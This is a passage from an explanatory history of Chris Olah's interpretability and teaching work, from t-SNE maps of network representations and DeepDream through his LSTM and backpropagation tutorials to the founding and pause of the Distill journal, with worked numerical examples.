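PCA can only shrink distances, so points far apart in a PCA plot are also far apart in the original data, but points that look close may not be. Points close together in a t-SNE plot are usually true neighbours, though the gaps between clusters mean little. Olah regarded the methods as complementary, since no flat picture can preserve everything.

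### From maps of data to a map of networks

*Visualizing MNIST* mapped raw images of handwritten digits. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah applied the same methods to the representations that networks compute from their input. He trained a network with one hidden layer of a hundred units on the digits and plotted them before and after that layer. The classes, tangled at the input, were much better separated after the hidden layer.

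The translation system reads an English sentence word by word, compresses it into one list of numbers and produces the French from that. Olah drew these lists with t-SNE and was surprised to find that the map mostly grouped sentences by their first word, when he had expected some richer grouping. He suggested that the network might be stressing the information it needed at that moment, to produce the first French word, and that the first word might also be the hardest, because the network can use the preceding words to produce each later one. He did not test either idea. The map is still better evidence for his approach than a tidy picture of word clusters, because it showed the researchers something they hadn't expected about a working system.

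He then wanted to compare networks with one another. Training a network twice gives two different sets of numbers, even if both networks do the same thing. Two units may have swapped places, or the whole representation may be rotated or flipped. None of these changes affects the distances between data points, so Olah compared the distances:

1. Run the same images through every network and record the output of the layer of interest.
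2. For each network, make a table of the distances between every pair of images.
3. Write each table out as one long list of numbers, and measure how far apart the lists are.
4. Use t-SNE to place the networks on a page, so that networks with similar tables are close together.

Here is an invented example with three images, a, b and c, and three networks with two units each:

| Network | a | b | c | Distances ab, ac, bc |
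|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 3, 4, 5 |
| Q | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (4, 0) | 3, 4, 5 |
| R | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | 4, 3, 5 |

Q is P with its two units swapped, so their distance tables are identical. R differs from P because it places a closer to c than to b. Yet in raw coordinates, P is much closer to R (a distance of 1.4) than to Q (7.1).

Hinton named the method "meta-SNE". A reader of the October post had suggested a similar comparison in the comments, and Olah had heard that neuroscientists might do something like it. Neuroscientists did use a similar method, called representational similarity analysis. Meta-SNE has a weakness that Olah did not discuss. Doubling all of a network's outputs doubles the distances between them, so two networks can still end up far apart even if they represent exactly the same images as alike.

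In the finished map, each dot is one network's representation of MNIST, and hovering over a dot shows a picture of that representation. Olah drew no specific finding from the map but suggested how it might be used. For example, researchers could watch a network move across the map during training and lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) if it veered towards known failures. They could also check whether two equally accurate networks work in the same way.

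He learned more from simple PCA pictures of single layers, in which the type of unit visibly affects the representation. Sigmoid units, which map every number into the range from 0 to 1, mostly give values near the two ends, so their data gather at the corners of a cube. ReLU units often give exactly zero, so their data extend from the origin in spouts.

### DeepDream

All these maps show how a layer arranges many examples, but not which feature of a picture a particular unit responds to. Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer in Zurich, took up that question. He worked on filtering spam and pornography out of search results and studied neural networks in his spare time at work.

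Miller's *DeepDream* dates Mordvintsev's discovery to the early hours of 18 May 2015, but Bailey's *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (2019) reproduces one of the pictures with the date 16 May. Mordvintsev told Bailey that he woke from a nightmare and tried an experiment he had long had in mind, making a network add detail to a photograph. In a picture of a cat, the network added extra eyes and parts of dogs all over the cat's body, which was not the kind of detail he expected.

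Mordvintsev kept the network's weights fixed and changed the picture, whereas training changes the weights. Suppose a unit's output is twice the first pixel's value minus the second's. If both pixels are at 0.5, the output is 0.5. It rises by 2 for every increase of 1 in the first pixel and falls by 1 for the same increase in the second, so the slopes are 2 and −1. Adding a tenth of its slope to each pixel gives 0.7 and 0.4, which doubles the output to 1. Repeating such steps across a whole photograph gradually brings out whatever the chosen unit responds to.

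Olah, still an intern, helped explain the work to the public. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described two versions in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog that June. In one, they started from random noise and changed it until the network classified it as, for example, a banana. This worked only if they also required neighbouring pixels to be similar, as in natural photographs. The idea of changing the image was not new, and they cited earlier research on it.

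In the other version, which became famous, they took a photograph and strengthened whatever a whole layer had already detected. *Feature Visualization*, a later article by Olah and colleagues, describes this as maximizing the square of the layer's outputs. The slope of a² is 2a, so a unit with an output of 3 is pushed three times as hard as one with an output of 1. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more like one, which strengthens the response to birds on the next pass. Early layers produced strokes and ornaments, and later ones produced whole animals. Many of the animals were dogs because, as Bailey explains, the network's training pictures included 120 dog breeds.

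The most useful picture in the post was a plainer one, in which the dumbbells the researchers generated came with a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. They did not report checking the training pictures or testing the network on dumbbells lying on the floor. Even so, an accuracy test could easily miss such a mistake if its photographs also showed arms.

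The three authors acknowledged that this was far from an explanation, writing that researchers understood "surprisingly little of why certain models work and others don't". Three years later Mordvintsev told Bailey that he still couldn't say he understood what was happening. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) noted that even later pictures of what single neurons detect did not show how those neurons affect the network's decisions.

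Full understanding long remained the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Cammarata is more hopeful about the original goal, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in very large models, by studying them directly.

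## Explanation as a contribution: the 2015 tutorials and the move to Distill

In his 2014 essays, Olah mixed explanation with his own theorems and experiments. From August to October 2015, he wrote mostly about methods that specialists already knew. He had rehearsed the first two of these explanations in seminars he taught, much as Nielsen did for his textbook.

### A memory with gates

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and passes a list of numbers from each step to the next. In principle, this lets it use information from much earlier in the sequence. Olah's example is a text that begins "I grew up in France" and later reaches "I speak fluent". To predict "French", the network needs the word "France", which it may have read many steps earlier. In practice, training rarely finds weights that carry information that far.

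The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second list of numbers that serves as a memory. In *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015), posted on 27 August, Olah compares this memory to a conveyor belt, because information can travel along it almost unchanged. At each step the network computes "gates", numbers between 0 and 1, from the current input and its own previous output. It also computes a candidate, a new value between −1 and 1 that it could store. The update for each entry in the memory is

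new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

Olah suggests that a language model might store the gender of a sentence's subject, so that later pronouns match. Suppose one entry is positive for a woman and negative for a man, and stands at 0.8 when the text turns to a male subject. If the forget gate is 0.1, the input gate 0.9 and the candidate −0.7, the new value is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = 0.08 − 0.63 = −0.55

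An output gate controls how much of the memory the network uses at this step. If that gate is 0.8, the output is 0.8 × tanh(−0.55), or about −0.40. With a forget gate of 1 and an input gate of 0, the memory would have stayed at 0.8.

Olah admits that the full set of equations looks intimidating. He shows the whole mechanism once, tells readers not to worry about the details yet, and explains what the boxes, circles and lines mean. The next drawing shows only the memory line, and the one after that a single gate. Then he returns to the whole mechanism and fades most of it so that the forget gate stands out, with its equation alongside. Further drawings do the same for the input gate and candidate, the update, and the output gate. The example about gender continues throughout, so readers take in only one new part at a time.

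### One pass backwards

Four days later, in *Calculus on Computational Graphs* (2015), Olah explained backpropagation, the algorithm that finds how a network's error changes with each of its weights. He used a formula small enough to work by hand, e = (a + b)(b + 1), and split it into three operations:

c = a + b

d = b + 1

e = c × d

With a = 2 and b = 1, c is 3, d is 2 and e is 6. Olah draws each quantity as a node, with arrows to the quantities that depend on it, and labels every arrow with a slope. Raising a by a small amount raises c by the same amount, so the slope from a to c is 1. The slopes from b to c and from b to d are also 1. Because e is c times d, its slope is 2 with respect to c and 3 with respect to d.

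You can find how one quantity affects another by multiplying the slopes along each path between them and adding the products. The one path from a to e gives 1 × 2 = 2. The two paths from b to e, one through c and one through d, give 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5. As a check, raising b to 1.01 makes e 3.01 × 2.01, or about 6.05, a rise of about five times the change in b.

Listing every path soon becomes impractical. If three arrows lead from X to Y and three more from Y to Z, there are nine paths from X to Z. Ten such stages in a row have 59,049 paths but only 30 arrows. Adding up the slopes wherever paths meet, before going further, avoids this problem because the calculation then uses each arrow only once.

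This works in either direction. A forward pass from b gives the effect of b on every later quantity, but the effect of a needs another pass. A backward pass from e gives the slopes for c, d, a and b together. With two inputs, that only halves the work, but a neural network may have millions of weights and a single error, so one backward pass replaces millions of forward ones. Olah says this can make training up to ten million times faster, the difference between a week and 200,000 years. For a function with one input and many outputs, the forward direction is faster.

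When Olah first understood backpropagation, he thought it was just the chain rule from calculus and wondered why it had taken so long to discover. His answer was that training with derivatives looks sensible only to someone who knows they can be computed efficiently, and few people would look for an efficient way to compute them without a use in mind. He thought most of the work was in framing the question.

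Backpropagation also explains why ordinary recurrent networks have trouble with long sequences, a point Olah mentions but doesn't work through. A path back through 100 steps multiplies 100 slopes. If each is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, so training gets almost no signal from a word that far back. Along an LSTM's memory line, the slope for each step is the forget gate's value. If that value stays at 0.99, about 37% of the signal remains after 100 steps.

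The other two posts that autumn drew on other fields. In September Olah, who had written ImplicitCAD in the functional language Haskell, speculated that deep learning might one day look like a branch of functional programming. For example, a recurrent network that reads a sentence has the same form as a "fold", a standard operation that works through a list while updating a running result. *Visual Information Theory* (2015), posted on 14 October, shows the average length of a message as an area. In its example, an imaginary friend, Bob, says "dog" half the time, "cat" a quarter of the time, and "fish" and "bird" an eighth each. Codes of 1, 2, 3 and 3 binary digits for these words average 1.75 digits a word. This is the lowest average any code can achieve, and it is called the entropy.

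### Hours spent and hours saved

Most of Olah's articles took between 50 and 200 hours to write. By March 2017 people had read them more than two million times in total, and university courses were using some of them. In 2021 Olah told 80,000 Hours that the LSTM tutorial was his most-read piece and had been read several million times. Saving a million readers one second each saves about 278 hours in total, which is more than most of his articles took to write.

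Olah also had a theory about why experts who work hard on an explanation often make it worse. When readers complain, experts add detail, which gives readers even more to keep in mind. Experts don't notice this because they already know the terms and don't need to hold them in working memory, which Olah says has room for about seven items. (Many psychologists now say closer to four.) Experts also know why the topic is worth the effort, and readers may not. Olah's remedies, which he distinguishes from leaving out the difficult idea, include diagrams, notes on equations, reminders in the margin, and fewer new terms.

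His argument for why a whole field should care is about how costs grow. If everyone in a field of n people explains their work once, the effort of explaining grows in proportion to n. If everyone also tries to understand everyone else, there are n(n − 1) acts of understanding, so that effort grows roughly with the square of n. Suppose a quick explanation takes 10 hours to write and each reader 2 hours to understand, while a careful one takes 20 hours to write and 1 hour to understand. The total hours are then:

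| People in the field | Quick explanations | Careful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 280 | 290 |
| 100 | 20,800 | 11,900 |

Among ten people, careful writing takes slightly more time than it saves, but among a hundred it saves almost half the work. If each person can spare only 100 hours, the field can grow to 46 people with quick explanations and 81 with careful ones before its members have to start ignoring one another's work. Olah thinks fields split into specialities for this reason. Real researchers never read everything, so the actual saving is smaller than the table shows. The table also leaves out that the writer puts in the ten extra hours while other people get the benefit.

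### Research debt

On 20 March 2017 Olah told his readers that he did not plan to write more deep-learning articles on the site. He had long felt insecure about his work, and about a year earlier the insecurity had become acute. As far as he could tell, his main contribution was that he could both draw and understand machine learning. He did his best work explaining other people's discoveries, which felt secondary, even illegitimate, in a research field.

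By 2021 he was describing the same combination as an advantage. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been neither an exceptional illustrator nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he was very plausibly the best in the world at combining the two. He thinks useful combinations of skills attract much less competition because schools and employers train many people in each standard skill.

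In 2017, Olah responded to the insecurity with an idea he called research debt. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) takes the name from technical debt, programmers' term for the extra work that hastily written software creates later. Shan Carter, a colleague at Google Brain, illustrated the essay. He and Olah define research debt as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor", where interpretive labor is the work of making ideas understandable. The debt includes poor writing, clumsy notation and half-digested ideas. They compare learning a field to climbing a mountain that every generation makes taller, and argue that much of the climb is unnecessary because people could build staircases.

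On this view, someone who clears the debt is doing research. A good explanation often changes the idea, and Olah and Carter thought this could take as much understanding as the original discovery. They thought research was poorly explained because explaining took time away from getting results, and because people who wanted to specialise in it had no career path. They doubted that many researchers wrote obscurely on purpose.

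Olah gave his readers three reasons for moving to Distill, the new journal he was editing with Carter. He wanted to help build an ecosystem in which others could make a career of explaining research, and he put $25,000 towards a prize for such work. He also wanted to collaborate, which was awkward on a personal blog because readers give most of the credit to its owner. Finally, he wanted some distance between himself and his deep-learning writing. Every new post had to match the standard of the last, and he felt uneasy about using the blog's audience, which had come for neural networks, to discuss animal welfare or his time supporting a man accused of terrorism.

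### The first Distill articles

Distill had already been running informally for months. ML Anthology's *Distill 2016* lists four articles from that year, three of them co-authored by Olah. The fourth, by Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson, was about how t-SNE plots can mislead, a problem Olah had run into with his split cluster of zeros. Readers could adjust t-SNE's settings and watch the plot change.

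The earliest of the four, *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016), was published on 8 September and continued the LSTM tutorial. The tutorial had ended with a common forecast that the next big step would be a technique called attention, which the new article explained. The translation system whose sentences Olah had mapped in 2015 compressed each sentence into one list of numbers. With attention, the network keeps a list for every word. At each step of the translation, it computes another list, called a query, and scores each stored list by how well it matches the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then averages the stored lists using those weights.

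Choosing only the best match would make training hard. A tiny change in a score would usually leave the choice unchanged, so the slope that backpropagation needs would be zero. Weighting the matches avoids this because every score then affects the result a little.

Olah and Carter guessed that recurrent networks with such additions would become important. They were right about attention but less so about recurrence. In 2017 other researchers at Google published the transformer, which uses attention without a recurrent network, and almost all large language models are now transformers. People still use LSTMs for smaller tasks, such as forecasting from sensor readings. Gated memory has also partly returned in some recent language models, which combine attention with layers that carry a memory from word to word and use gates to let parts of it fade.

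*Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* lists Olah's own blog post first in its references, as the source for LSTMs, and omits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's paper. The blog post was probably more useful to readers who wanted to learn about LSTMs, but leaving out the paper was an odd choice for people who were about to campaign for fairer academic credit.

### A journal for explanations

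Distill formally launched on 20 March 2017, the same day as Olah's farewell. The introduction to his 80,000 Hours interview and Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) both wrongly give the founding year as 2018. In *Distill* (2017), an announcement on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research among the partners. They planned a journal, prizes, and software for making interactive articles.

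Michael Nielsen, Olah's old mentor, sat on Distill's steering committee. In his own launch post, *Distill* (Nielsen, 2017), he hoped that readers would eventually be able to change a model inside an article and immediately see the effect. He also stressed that Distill had a serial number like any other journal and that its articles would appear in Google Scholar, so authors could get academic credit for them.

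By August 2018, according to Distill (2018), the journal had over a million readers and its papers averaged 23 citations each, but there were only 12 of them. The editors were volunteers with research jobs, and mentoring contributors on one article could take them 20 to 80 hours. They had received 59 entries for the prize, some of them whole lecture series, and had not yet chosen a winner.

### What Olah got wrong

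By 2021 Olah no longer believed two of the assumptions behind Distill. One was that people didn't write good explanations because they got no reward for it. He told 80,000 Hours that the main obstacle was the effort required. If a tutorial takes five times as much work as an ordinary paper, counting it as one paper won't persuade many people to write it. Those who do write tutorials mostly do it because they care a great deal about them.

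He had also expected universities and employers to take explanations more seriously if they appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In his experience, most institutions were either flexible and judged the work on its merits wherever it appeared, or traditional and considered Distill too strange to count. One university was flexible enough to encourage him to apply for a professorship, though he had no degree.

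Some critics also thought it corrupt for Distill's editors to publish in their own journal. Olah co-wrote 7 of the first 12 articles listed on Distill's website and 5 of the remaining 18. These counts leave out two editorial notices and treat each multi-part series as one article. The journal's rules barred editors from any part in reviewing their own papers and required an outsider to act as editor if there was a conflict of interest. These rules protected individual decisions, but a small group of friends and colleagues still didn't look like a neutral institution. Olah defended the practice by saying that few people made interactive papers, and that most of them either helped to run Distill or knew someone who did.

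The editors announced a one-year break on 2 July 2021, which later became indefinite. The notice (Distill, 2021), which Olah drafted with Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam, repeated his two conclusions and described a team that was burning out. Editors had spent 50 hours or more improving some early articles and then had to decide whether to accept them. They had also held back several articles of their own to avoid criticism, even though they thought readers would benefit.

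The notice attributed the shortage of articles partly to "the unusual combination of scientific and design expertise" they required. Olah had been proud of that combination, which had made his blog stand out. Few people had both skills, so Distill had few potential writers and editors.

The editors now recommended that authors self-publish most articles on separate websites. A site made for one article would still give Olah the neutral place to collaborate that he wanted, since it belongs to no single author, and it needs no journal. The editors still thought Distill had been useful as an example and as a place to experiment. In one experiment, researchers spent months writing public responses to a disputed paper, far more effort than reviewers usually put in.

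The term "distillation" has outlasted the journal and is now an ordinary word on the AI Alignment Forum for making a complex subject easier to understand. The forum's reference page *Distillation & Pedagogy* (Raemon, 2020) quotes the essay on research debt.

Olah kept using the old site, mostly for shorter and less technical pieces. *Collaboration & Credit Principles* (2019) advises researchers to be generous with credit, to state what each author did, and to label the order of authors on a draft "not finalized" until everyone has agreed to it. He also posted notes on whether to go to university and on developing taste in research problems. He returned to neural networks in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a list of reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. The first is that he can record every neuron in an artificial network, for as many inputs as he likes.
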